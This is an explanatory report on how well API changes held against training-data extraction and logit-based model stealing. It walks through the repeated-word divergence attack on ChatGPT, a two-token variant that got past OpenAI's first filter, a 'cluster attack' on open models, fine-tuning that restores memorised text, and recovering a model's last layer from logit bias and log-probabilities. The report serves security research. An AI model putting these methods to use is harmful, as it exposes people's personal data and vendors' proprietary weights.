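# How well API changes have held against training-data extraction and logit-based model stealing

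## What are the two kinds of attack, and what did vendors change to stop them?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies sell access to such models over the internet but keep the models and their training text on their own servers. Security researchers have found two kinds of attack that a customer can carry out by sending the right requests. One recovers passages of the training text, and the other recovers part of the model's internal numbers. Vendors responded by changing what their interfaces accept and return, but it is still unclear whether those changes removed the weaknesses or only blocked the published attacks.

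### How a company makes a model and sells access to it

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each token from the tokens before it, across a huge amount of text, much of it from the public internet. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct token slightly more likely. Some passages end up stored in the weights closely enough for the model to reproduce them word for word or nearly so, although the process isn't designed to do this. Researchers call such passages memorised text, and many studies count a passage only if at least 50 tokens in a row match.

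A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore add alignment training. Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* as a standard process that tunes a model to follow users' instructions harmlessly. It turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some requests. Because alignment training comes after pretraining, it changes the behaviour of a model that already holds the memorised text.

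Customers use the finished model through a chat website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the vendor's software. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the older form of its API takes one free-form string, the prompt. The newer form takes a list of messages, and both return text.

Some APIs also return numbers. Before a model produces a token, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, its probability is

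*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Take an invented vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The logarithms of those, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the log-probabilities equal the gaps between the logits (one unit each here), so a vendor that hands out log-probabilities is handing out nearly everything the logits contain. In practice vendors return them only for the likeliest few tokens. The programmer Simon Willison, in *LLM 0.11*, the release notes for his own tool for querying models, described what OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct offered: each token of the answer came with up to five alternatives and their scores.

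Along with a prompt, customers can send a setting called logit bias, which adds, before the softmax, a number they choose to the logits of tokens they choose. In the example above, a bias of 5 on the third token raises its probability from 0.09 to about 0.94. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) mentions two ordinary uses, blocking unwanted tokens and steering the text. OpenAI allowed a bias between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens per request.

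Some vendors also sell access to a fine-tuning interface, where customers upload examples and the vendor trains the model further on them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), every API customer could fine-tune GPT-4o from 20 August 2024, and a variant based on reinforcement learning (training by reward) followed on 7 May 2025. An attacker can therefore work with the log-probabilities, the logit bias and the fine-tuning data as well as the prompt.

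### Training-data extraction

Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text from its training set by querying it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and Hayase, 2023) studies attackers who can do this efficiently and without knowing beforehand what the training set contains. Such an attacker can learn something new, such as a stranger's phone number. Someone who already has a newspaper article, enters half of it and gets the other half back learns only that the model memorised it, though that may interest a court.

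Proving that an output is training text takes work, because models also write plausible text that nobody has published. In an early study of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, researchers searched the internet by hand for each suspect passage. Carlini, who co-wrote that study, has since written that the team could check only about 1,800 candidates and confirmed 600 of them, so the often-quoted 600 depends at least as much on how many passages the team could check as on the model. For the 2023 paper, the team instead used an automatic comparison against roughly ten terabytes of web text.

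The 2023 work was the first to extract training data from a commercial chat product whose alignment training had probably made such leaks harder. The team asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word until it diverged, meaning that it stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, some of which came from the training set. The attack made the model emit training data at 150 times its normal rate. A tester who sent only ordinary questions would have seen almost none of this data and might well have concluded that the model had memorised little.

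Training-data leaks mostly harm third parties. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reports that the team extracted a few megabytes of training data, including a large amount of personally identifying information. The output also included verbatim pages from news sites, blogs and fan wikis, which are usually copyrighted. The vendor faces legal risk and some embarrassment. Nasr and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that benign users can extract memorised samples too.

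### Logit-based model stealing

Model stealing means recovering some or all of a model's weights through queries. Logit-based stealing targets the last layer, a table of weights called the output projection matrix. The model turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the internal vector, whose length is the model's hidden dimension, or width. It then multiplies this vector by the matrix to get one logit per token. Because every set of logits comes from multiplying by the same matrix, a customer who collects enough of them can use linear algebra to recover the width and then the matrix.

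In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this attack on commercial models, with OpenAI's permission. They extracted the entire last layer of OpenAI's small ada and babbage models for under $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. For two versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they extracted only the width, at a cost of $200 for one and $800 for the other. They estimated that extracting the whole layer would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths and asked the team not to publish those for gpt-3.5-turbo. Finlayson and colleagues, who found the same weakness independently, did publish an estimate. They measured gpt-3.5-turbo's width as no more than 4,600 to 4,650, and guessed 4,096 because designers usually choose powers of two.

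Logit-based model stealing recovers only a model's last layer. In LLaMA 7B, an openly released model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, that layer has about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues recovered the layer only up to an unknown linear transformation, saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer, and did not think the stolen layer had any immediate practical use. Competitors can still learn from the width, because it tends to rise with the total number of weights, which vendors keep secret. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had a width of 4,096, and reasoned from this that it probably used about 7 billion weights for each token. They added that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its weights at a time.

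The larger worry is the precedent this attack set, because before 2024 most specialists, including several of the people who carried it out, thought that precisely stealing a commercial model's weights was impractical. Finlayson and colleagues were less worried and thought vendors might reasonably leave the leak open, since outsiders could use it to check whether a vendor had quietly swapped or altered a model. Hardly anyone would make that argument for a leak of private phone numbers, and this difference should affect how durable each patch needs to be.

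### Exploits, vulnerabilities and three tests

The researchers who published the repeated-word attack warned at the time that vendors could easily block it without fixing the underlying problem. They borrowed software security's distinction between a vulnerability, which is a flaw that somebody could attack, and an exploit, which is a particular attack that uses the flaw.

Their example was a hypothetical website that looks up users by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database command. A visitor who types a piece of command language instead of a name can make the database delete a table of records. The site's owner could install a firewall that drops every request containing the phrase for deleting a table. That would stop this visitor, but other commands do similar damage without the phrase. The owner could instead rewrite the query code so that the database treats anything a visitor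 types as a name to look up, even if it contains a command.

A filter on repeated words resembles the firewall. The team describes the repeated word as only an exploit of two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT: it had memorised much of its training text, and it could be pushed into divergence. A change that stops a known attack but leaves the weakness in place is an exploit patch. For model stealing, it is harder to tell an exploit patch from a real fix. If the vulnerability lies in the mathematics of the last layer, only a different model design removes it. If it lies in an interface that lets customers work out the logits, a change to the API might count as a real fix. The second reading seems fairer to the vendors, provided that no other feature of the API reveals the logits.

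Since people can argue about where a vulnerability lies, it helps to judge each patch by what an attacker can still do. Three questions cover most of it:

1. Does the original attack still work? A tester repeats the published method against the service as the vendor sells it today.
2. Does a close variant work? The tester keeps the mechanism and changes the detail that the patch looks for, such as repeating a pair of tokens where the filter checks for one.
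3. Does a different route reach the same secret? The tester goes after the same training text or the same layer through another part of the service, for instance the fine-tuning interface.

The firewall in the example blocks the original string, but not a reworded command or a second way into the same database. The rewritten query code blocks the command however it is worded, though someone could still reach the records with a stolen administrator's password. A patch can also work partially. If a variant succeeds but takes a thousand times the resources, the patch still helps, and how much depends on what the secret is worth to the attacker.

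### What the vendors changed, and when

OpenAI announced few of these changes, so most of the dates come from outsiders. The main source for the repetition filters is *Bye Bye Bye* (2024) by Breitenbach and Wood, who tested OpenAI's models for the file-storage company Dropbox and kept dated records of what the API refused. The post that accompanied the model-stealing paper, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), covers the limits on log-probabilities. Two threads on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logit_bias does not work now* and *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, record what customers noticed when their code stopped working.

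| Date | Vendor | Change | Attack affected | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI | Customers can no longer combine log-probabilities with "echo", an option that returns the prompt along with the answer | Model stealing | Carlini and colleagues |
| Around the end of November 2023; on record from 4 January 2024 | OpenAI | The API refuses prompts that repeat a single token many times | Extraction | Breitenbach and Wood |
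| After the extraction paper of 28 November 2023 | OpenAI | ChatGPT flags requests to repeat a word forever as a breach of its terms | Extraction | 404 Media |
| Seen 29 January 2024 | OpenAI | The filter also blocks repeated sequences of several tokens | Extraction | Breitenbach and Wood |
| Seen 29 January 2024 | OpenAI | The server cuts off long-running requests | Extraction, indirectly | Breitenbach and Wood |
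| Shortly before 3 March 2024 | Google | The API limits requests that use logit bias and log-probabilities together | Model stealing | *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* |
| 3 March 2024 | OpenAI | Logit bias still steers the answer but no longer alters the log-probabilities that the API returns | Model stealing | *Logit_bias does not work now* |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | The new model GPT-6 Astra offers no log-probabilities | Model stealing | OpenAI |

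Several entries in the table need a caveat. Breitenbach and Wood place the single-token filter both "after" the extraction paper and "by the time of" its release, so the filter's date is uncertain by days or weeks. OpenAI had seen a draft of the paper on 30 August 2023 and could have acted any time after that. The end of echo with log-probabilities was probably not a response to the model-stealing team, which notified vendors only in December 2023. It is in the table because it closed the most efficient way to collect log-probabilities for many positions in a text at once. The timeout also had another purpose. Breitenbach and Wood had complained that a short request could tie up a server for ten minutes or more, though OpenAI did not accept that this was a bug. A shorter answer presumably also leaves less room for divergence.

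In their post, the researchers describe the change of 3 March 2024 as a limit on sending logit bias and log-probabilities in one request, but customers in the forum threads found that OpenAI still accepted such requests and returned log-probabilities calculated without the bias. The result for an attacker is much the same. The researchers claimed only that the new limits made the theft considerably more expensive. Anthropic is not in the table because it had never offered logit bias, so the attack had never worked on its models.

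Most of the early changes came around the time researchers were due to publish. The model-stealing team gave vendors the customary 90 days, and both Google and OpenAI made their changes before the paper came out. Breitenbach and Wood reported the gap in the single-token filter on 24 January 2024 and saw it closed five days later. A publication deadline encourages a vendor to do whatever stops the reported attack soonest, and adding a filter is faster than retraining a model.

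OpenAI also widened its interface during the same months. It added log-probabilities to its Chat Completions API on 15 December 2023, the same month the model-stealing team was sending out its warnings, and by March 2024 a customer reported getting the top 20 instead of the top five. OpenAI's changelog lists the addition of log-probabilities but omits both repetition filters and the March 2024 restriction.

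The GPT-6 Astra entry does appear there, as a note for developers moving from older models. It gives no security reason. The same note rules out custom values for temperature and top_p, two settings that control how randomly the model chooses each token. Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2024 that an unrestricted temperature setting might offer another way to work out logits, so the new model happens to block that method too. The changelog entries for the models that followed, up to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, do not mention log-probabilities.

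## Did blocking repeated words stop ChatGPT from emitting training data?

OpenAI's repetition filters stopped the published attack on OpenAI's own service. A close variant got past the first filter, but OpenAI blocked it after Dropbox reported it. Both filters refuse certain prompts, so the memorised text stays in the model. How well they protect that text depends on whether an attacker needs repeated words to extract it.

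### What the attack recovered

In their 2023 study of ChatGPT, Nasr and colleagues first tried ordinary prompts. They gave gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model OpenAI then sold through its API, random five-token snippets of Wikipedia and asked it to write down each snippet and continue. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02% were part of 50-token sequences that appeared word for word in the team's collection of web text. This was the lowest rate of any model in the study. The rate was 0.031% for OPT 1.3B, a much smaller open model, and about 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that follows instructions but doesn't hold conversations.

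In the repeated-word attack, the model typically wrote the word several hundred times before it diverged, and most of the divergent text was nonsense. The attack still raised the share of tokens in matching sequences about 150-fold, to roughly 3%, around three times the instruct model's rate. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the team's post, reports a figure above 5% for the strongest configuration.

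In 2023, Nasr and colleagues reported that their attack had extracted over 10,000 unique memorised examples at a cost of $200. In the 2025 version of the paper, they raised the count to 27,171 for the same budget but left "more than 10,000" in the introduction. The longest example, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long, and several hundred others were over 1,000. The team also recovered whole poems, passages from novels, the abstract of a *Nature* paper and a bitcoin address.

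Nasr and colleagues checked 15,000 outputs for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and found memorised personal information in 16.9% of them. The 2025 version of the paper reports an automatic search for only phone numbers and email addresses, which found at least one in 9.5% of 15,309 outputs.

These counts are probably too low. The automatic comparison could only find text that was in the team's collection, and when the researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, compared with 70 in the collection. They also stopped after spending $200. They estimated the total statistically at no less than 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, but considered that estimate poor because it rested on so few examples. By analogy with an open model, GPT-Neo 6B, they guessed that the total was hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text.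 For that guess, they had to assume that the two models behave alike as the number of queries grows, which nobody outside OpenAI could check.

### How alignment training hid the text

The 0.02% rate under ordinary prompting could mean that the chat model had memorised very little, or that it had memorised a lot but alignment training kept it from emitting the text. Nasr and colleagues used the text they had already extracted to test which explanation was right.

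Researchers took the 1,000 longest strings that the chat model had emitted under divergence and asked it to complete each one, given all but the last 50 tokens. It produced the exact ending in 3.5% of cases and came within about five tokens of it in another 4%. In the remaining cases, more than 90% of the total, the model failed to complete text it had already emitted under a different prompt.

The team then gave the same openings to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI has aligned this model too, but it behaves much more like a plain text predictor. The model completed 75% of the strings exactly and came within five words of the original in 84% of cases.

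The 1,000 strings are a biased sample because they are long and the chat model had already emitted all of them. The 75% therefore doesn't estimate how much of its training set the instruct model memorised. The comparison between the two models is still sound, because both received the same strings. It suggests that both learned the passages in pretraining and that later training changed how readily each model emitted them. Nasr and colleagues point out that pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer than the training that follows, which would explain why later training erased so little.

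The experiment can't separate the effect of alignment training from that of the chat format. A chat service wraps each request in a conversation, with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model begins a new reply instead of directly continuing the customer's text. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues therefore name both alignment and the chat format as likely causes. The distinction makes no practical difference to a vendor, because neither removes anything from the weights.

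The training data was also hard to notice in the output. According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, Milad Nasr came across the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper, but the team realised only on 31 July that the output matched a public dataset. It also reports that several other researchers independently discovered the behaviour in early August without realising that they were looking at training data.

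A filter on repeated words does not stop other ways of extracting training data from OpenAI's models. OpenAI was also selling gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at the time, for $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, and that model emitted memorised text at a rate of about 0.85% when prompted with random snippets. Divergence was more productive and worked on the chat model. The fine-tuning attack in the 2025 paper does not need repeated words either.

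### What the filters blocked

OpenAI seems to have blocked the repeated-word attack before the paper came out. A reporter who tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* got a refusal, and 404 Media later reported a warning about terms of service.

Other services behaved differently when The Decoder tried the same request on GPT-3.5 for its article *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, GPT-3.5 repeated the word for a while and then produced unrelated text. On OpenAI's own API, it repeated the word without end and without an error message.

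Breitenbach and Wood supplied the rest of the public record with their tests for Dropbox in January 2024.

| When | Service | Test | Result | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At publication, November 2023 | ChatGPT | Request to repeat a word | Refusal | 404 Media |
| Soon after publication | GPT-3.5 on Azure | Request to repeat a word forever | Divergence; source of the text unknown | The Decoder |
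| Soon after publication | GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's API | Request to repeat a word forever | Endless repetition | The Decoder |
| Soon after publication | GPT-4 | Request to repeat a word forever | Refusal | The Decoder |
| 4 January 2024 | GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's API | Prompt full of one repeated token | Refusal | Breitenbach and Wood |
| 8 January 2024 | GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's API | Prompt full of a repeated two-token string | Divergence into software documentation | Breitenbach and Wood |
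| 9 January 2024 | GPT-4 on OpenAI's API | Prompt full of a repeated two-token phrase | Divergence into the Book of Genesis | Breitenbach and Wood |
| 12 January 2024 | GPT-4 on OpenAI's API | Request to repeat a two-token phrase forever | Repetition until the connection timed out | Breitenbach and Wood |
| 29 January 2024 | GPT-4 on OpenAI's API | The two-token string from 8 January | Refusal | Breitenbach and Wood |

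The Azure result comes from one reporter, who could not confirm that the text was training data. It does show that GPT-3.5 could still diverge on Azure when it no longer could on OpenAI's own service, so whatever OpenAI had changed had probably not been applied to Azure. A filter that refuses prompts doesn't explain the endless repetition on OpenAI's API, because it should have returned an error instead. OpenAI may also have changed the model or its settings, but it never said so.

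The January tests show the gap in the single-token filter. In April 2023, Breitenbach and Wood had found that long runs of repeated characters in a prompt could make OpenAI's models disregard their instructions. By October they had traced the effect to repeated tokens. In one test they put 16,000 copies of a single word between two questions, and GPT-3.5 skipped the first question and repeated one sentence until it reached its length limit. They therefore already had reason to try repeating pairs of tokens when OpenAI began refusing single repeated tokens.

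### Why pairs of tokens worked

The Dropbox result seems to contradict the 2023 paper. Nasr and colleagues had found that only single-token words made ChatGPT diverge. When asked to repeat a word of several tokens, ChatGPT either did so correctly or replied that it would not be productive. They measured the difference on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI returned probabilities for that model. After 250 repeats of a single token, the probability of another repeat fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

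The two teams were mostly testing different things. The 2023 finding is about a word that the model is asked to repeat in its answer, which gives it an instruction to follow and a regular pattern to continue. In the Dropbox tests that extracted text, the prompt already contained thousands of copies of the string. When a prompt consists only of repeats, the model has no instruction and must start a new reply after a very long run of the same tokens. This is the most likely reason for the different results, though neither team compared the two set-ups directly.

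One of Breitenbach and Wood's own tests supports this reading. On 12 January they asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, and it wrote more than 10,700 tokens of the phrase without diverging before the connection closed. This result agrees with the 2023 paper, although a prompt full of a two-token phrase had made GPT-4 diverge three days earlier.

OpenAI's first filter covered only single tokens, which Breitenbach and Wood attribute to the 2023 paper's emphasis on them. If they are right, OpenAI limited its filter to what the researchers had managed to exploit. The researchers had failed with multi-token words, but that result applied only to the form of request they had tried.

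### How strong is the Dropbox evidence?

The Dropbox tests showed that prompts could still cause divergence, but they provide much less evidence about how much training text an attacker could have collected.

The GPT-3.5 output described jq, a command-line tool for processing data, and four passages of 11, 21, 37 and 43 tokens matched the tool's public documentation. Breitenbach and Wood argue that a match of over 100 sequential tokens could hardly be random, but they reach that total by adding up the four separate passages, none of which meets the 50-token standard.

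Nasr and colleagues made that standard deliberately strict. They looked for overlaps between the training datasets and news articles written after those datasets existed, found no shared run longer than 25 tokens apart from direct quotations, and doubled that number to be safe. The passages of 37 and 43 tokens are well above 25, so coincidence is a poor explanation for them. But the repeated string contained the tool's name, jq, and the documentation is public, so an ordinary question about jq might have produced some of the same sentences. Breitenbach and Wood don't report making that comparison.

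When prompted with 12,000 copies of a phrase ending in "maiden", GPT-4 wrote out verses 16 to 27 of Genesis 24, in which a servant finds a wife for Isaac. The text was close to the 2016 English Standard Version but not identical. Asking GPT-4 directly to quote verses from that passage in all the versions it knew did not produce the same text, so the repeated prompt seems to have produced text that a plain request did not. However, the effect was unreliable, the Bible is among the most widely copied texts, and neither example contained anything private.

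The best evidence is that OpenAI, the only party that can search its own training set, confirmed that both findings were training-data extraction vulnerabilities, though it published no details of what it checked. Nasr and colleagues state in the 2025 version that their divergence attack worked on GPT-3.5 and failed on GPT-4. That is compatible with the Dropbox result if prompts filled with thousands of pairs succeed where theirs failed, but nobody has published a test that settles it.

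The multi-token filter that followed stopped the variant Dropbox had demonstrated, because the API now refused the string that had produced the jq text. It is unknown how many other strings the filter blocked, because no one, including OpenAI, has published a systematic test. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues wrote that their particular attack no longer worked but that the general problem of divergence remained.

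### Why repetition makes a model diverge

Research on the internals of open models suggests that literal repetition isn't the only cause of divergence, so even a thorough filter for repeated words might not prevent it.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues offered a first guess at why repeating a word made ChatGPT emit training data. To save computing time, developers join many documents into one long training sequence, with a special marker between them. The model learns to ignore everything before the marker because the documents are unrelated. OpenAI removes this marker from customers' prompts, but the team suspected that a long run of one token has the same effect, causing the model to ignore the conversation and start a new document. In LLaMA 7B, they found that as a token was repeated, its internal vector grew steadily more similar to that of the marker that opens a text.

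*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller account, which centers on attention, the part of a model that combines information from different tokens. In each attention layer, a token's new vector includes a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it, with weights that add up to one. Models of this kind put an unusually large share of the weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token contributes little information, so it can take the attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and the model writes less fluently without this sink.

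To form a sink, the model has to identify the first token. Yona and colleagues traced how LLaMA-2 does this:

1. In the first attention layer, each token gives most of its weight to tokens other than itself. The first token has nothing before it and can only attend to itself, which leaves a recognisable mark on its vector.
2. In an early layer, one or two neurons respond to the mark and add very large values to the vector. Later layers then give that token a large share of their attention.

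A long run of identical tokens breaks the first step. Suppose a prompt has *k* ordinary tokens followed by *n* copies of one token, and that all attention scores lie between −*B* and *B*. The last copy then gives the ordinary tokens a combined weight of at most

*k* / (*k* + *n* · exp(−2*B*))

and this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If all the scores are equal, ten ordinary tokens and 990 copies leave the ordinary tokens with 1% of the weight. The other 99% goes to the copies, and in the first layer every copy contributes exactly the same vector. The average is then almost what a single copy would get by attending only to itself. Yona and colleagues prove the general result, that the last copy's final vector converges to the vector the token would have if it stood alone. The model thus treats repeated tokens as if each were the first in a text, and large amounts of attention go to the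 wrong places.

The team tested this by switching off the neurons from the second step. The very large values shrank for both the first token and the repeated tokens, which is good evidence that both depend on the same neurons. Producing a false sink took 450 repeats in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some tokens never produced one. Nasr and colleagues had seen similar variation in ChatGPT, where the word "company" yielded over 164 times as much training text as "know".

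#### A variant without repetition

In LLaMA-2, different parts of the first attention layer handle different groups of tokens. Yona and colleagues reasoned that a sequence of different tokens from one group should have the same effect as repetition, because the part that handles them has no tokens outside the group to attend to. They confirmed that such sequences produced the same large internal values. They call this the cluster attack and conclude that it would easily bypass a filter for repeated tokens.

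The conclusion is plausible, but the team tested it only on open models. They found the groups by inspecting LLaMA-2's weights, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's models, and the first layer worked this way only in LLaMA-2. They did not measure how often the cluster attack extracts training data. The groups might also help explain why pairs of tokens worked for Dropbox, if both tokens in a pair belonged to the same group, but this is speculation without access to OpenAI's weights.

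#### A fix inside the model

Yona and colleagues used the same analysis to design a fix. They took the responsible neuron's output at the second token of the prompt, where it is normally low, and copied that value to every later position. This preserves the first token's attention sink and prevents any other token from acquiring one. Unlike a filter, the fix doesn't depend on the prompt's wording, so it should also work against the cluster attack.

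The edit had little effect on standard benchmarks. LLaMA-2 gained slightly on four of five tests and lost 0.18 points on the fifth. LLaMA-1 hardly changed except for a loss of 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Mistral lost between 0.48 and 1.11 points on all five. The team calls these differences negligible, which is fair for the LLaMA models but slightly understates Mistral's losses.

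It is less clear how well the edit prevents extraction. The evidence is a set of examples in which an edited model keeps repeating the word. Yona and colleagues don't report how much training text the model emitted before and after the edit. They also say that the edit doesn't fully remove this model design's weakness to repeated tokens, and that they don't know how an attention sink leads to memorised text. Their clearest example of a leak, from the open model Pythia-12b, was a paraphrase of a web page and would not count as memorised under the 50-token standard. They therefore explain why a model stops repeating the word, but not why ChatGPT then recited its training data so often.

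### Do newer models still diverge?

Models often diverged, but they recited memorised text afterwards much less often. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 open models for the 2025 version, and all of them diverged, at very different rates. Two Pythia models diverged into memorised text in less than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B did so in less than 0.14%.

The researchers also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released after the attack on ChatGPT was public. The model diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts. Training text made up 0.35% of the tokens in those divergent outputs and came from 23 documents. The test cost $113, or nearly $5 per document, while each example from ChatGPT had cost less than one cent, based on the 2025 count. Prices and units differ between the two tests, but the gap is wide enough to make the attack unattractive to someone who wants training text in bulk.

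A low yield from repetition does not establish that Gemini had memorised little, because the method can fail to extract text that a model has memorised. Pythia 6.9B hardly ever recited training text under divergence, but when it was prompted with random snippets, 0.55% of its output tokens belonged to memorised sequences. Nasr and colleagues suspected in 2023 that ChatGPT was unusually vulnerable because OpenAI had trained it many times on the same text, which lets a smaller and cheaper model perform well. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

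*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash could still diverge from repeating a word, whereas GPT-5-mini kept repeating it, but the study did not attempt to extract training data. Nobody appears to have published a retest in 2026, so there is no public measurement of how much training text current models would emit when asked to repeat words.

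## Does fine-tuning bring memorised text back?

In the main published studies, fine-tuning brought memorised text back in chat models that had mostly stopped emitting it, though the amounts varied widely. GPT-3.5 changed the most. After it was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples through OpenAI's own service, memorised text made up about a sixth of its output, and the experiment cost $3. The prompts were ordinary, so a filter on repeated words would not have caught them.

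### Why a prompt filter misses this route

Fine-tuning gets past a prompt filter because it changes the model before the customer sends any prompt. If the customer's training examples give the first few words of a passage and then the rest of it, the fine-tuned model goes back to continuing text, much as it did before alignment training.

The customer's examples come after alignment training, so they can override the habits it created. This may take only a small change to the model. OpenAI hasn't published how its service works, but Nasr and colleagues suspect that it uses a common shortcut such as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves each original table of weights *W* untouched and learns a correction, the product of two thin tables *B* and *A*:

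*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 table, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, then *B* and *A* together hold 262,144 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. *B* and *A* can change how the model responds, but the original weights still hold everything the model memorised in pretraining.

### An early test with Enron's emails

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 to fine-tuning on 22 August 2023. Within about two months, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Janus Interface* that customers could use it to recover personal data. They worked with a public archive of emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Earlier researchers believed the archive was in GPT-3.5's training data. The team fine-tuned the model on ten people's names and email addresses, then asked it for other people's addresses. It got 69.9% right. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around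 refusals, produced no correct addresses, even when the prompt included five examples.

Some of that 69.9% may be guesswork, because company addresses often follow a pattern based on the person's name. Chen and colleagues' own tests on GPT-2 give reason to suspect this. The largest version recovered 35.19% of all the addresses in the test, but only 3.71% of those outside Enron's domain. In another test, when every fine-tuning example was a yahoo.com address, nearly 90% of the model's answers were yahoo.com addresses too. The jailbroken GPT-3.5 mostly gave addresses outside Enron's domain, so it could have scored zero only because it hadn't learned to use that domain.

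But when the team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7b, a small open model from Meta, on 100 of the Enron pairs, it answered with an email address 98.2% of the time and never got one right. If the pattern alone were enough, the model should have got some addresses right. Chen and colleagues think Meta had removed the Enron emails from the model's training data, which would explain the failure. The GPT-3.5 figure is therefore probably a mixture of recall and guessing, and the paper doesn't separate the two.

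OpenAI acknowledged the finding. It concerns a model and a service from 2023, so it is now mostly of historical interest, but it raised a question. Later studies had to answer whether a fine-tuned model recalls the text or has only learned to produce something similar.

### What 1,000 examples did to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Nasr and colleagues avoided the guessing problem by counting only long verbatim matches. In late 2023 and early 2024 they built two sets of 1,000 fine-tuning examples. One contained random documents from the Pile, a public collection of training text. The other contained memorised strings that their repeated-word attack had already extracted from ChatGPT. Each example trained the model to produce a whole passage from its first few tokens.

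They then prompted each fine-tuned model with 1,000 random snippets of Wikipedia and counted memorised text as in their earlier tests, leaving out any sequence that also appeared in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After random documents | After memorised strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

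*Share of output tokens that belonged to memorised sequences, as measured by Nasr and colleagues.*

The GPT-3.5 experiments cost $3 and the GPT-4 experiments $30. The method worked on GPT-4, which had resisted the repeated-word attack. However, OpenAI had given the team limited research access to GPT-4 fine-tuning, so an ordinary customer may not have been able to do the same at the time. The team fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat themselves, using LoRA as a stand-in for OpenAI's unknown fine-tuning method.

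The paper describes the best GPT-3.5 result as both a 210-fold increase and a more than 900-fold increase, because it uses two baselines. The 210 compares 16.87% with the 0.08% in the table, which came from the same 1,000 prompts. The 900 seems to rest on the 0.02% rate from the team's earlier test of 50 million tokens, although the rounded figures give about 840. Neither baseline is wrong, but the 0.08% rests on very few answers. Only about three in 1,000 (0.29%) contained any memorised text before fine-tuning, so one more would have changed the multiple a lot. The rates are a better guide to the risk than the multiples. GPT-4's increase was only 19-fold because it started higher, but 20.46% of its answers contained memorised text after fine-tuning, compared with 23.73% for GPT-3.5.

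Most of the leaked text had little to do with the prompt. GPT-3.5 typically generated about 70 tokens of new text before reproducing a memorised passage, and GPT-4 about 100. The median memorised passage was around 500 characters long. Personal details were rare. Only three of GPT-3.5's answers contained phone numbers or email addresses, whereas 9.5% of outputs from the repeated-word attack did. The fine-tuning attack was therefore less harmful per answer to the people named in the training data.

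#### Asking for a particular text

Unlike the repeated-word attack, fine-tuning also let the team choose which text to target. They trained GPT-3.5 on longer openings, then gave it the beginning of a document and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched the document exactly.

The fine-tuned model reproduced over 75% of the memorised strings held out of its fine-tuning data, compared with 3.5% for the ordinary chat model in a similar test. However, these strings were an easy target because ChatGPT had already emitted all of them. The researchers also tested excerpts from published books and toxic web text, without knowing whether OpenAI had trained on them. The model completed 50 tokens for about 4% of these documents and 75 tokens for 2.5%. GPT-4 did slightly better on the books, at about 6%.

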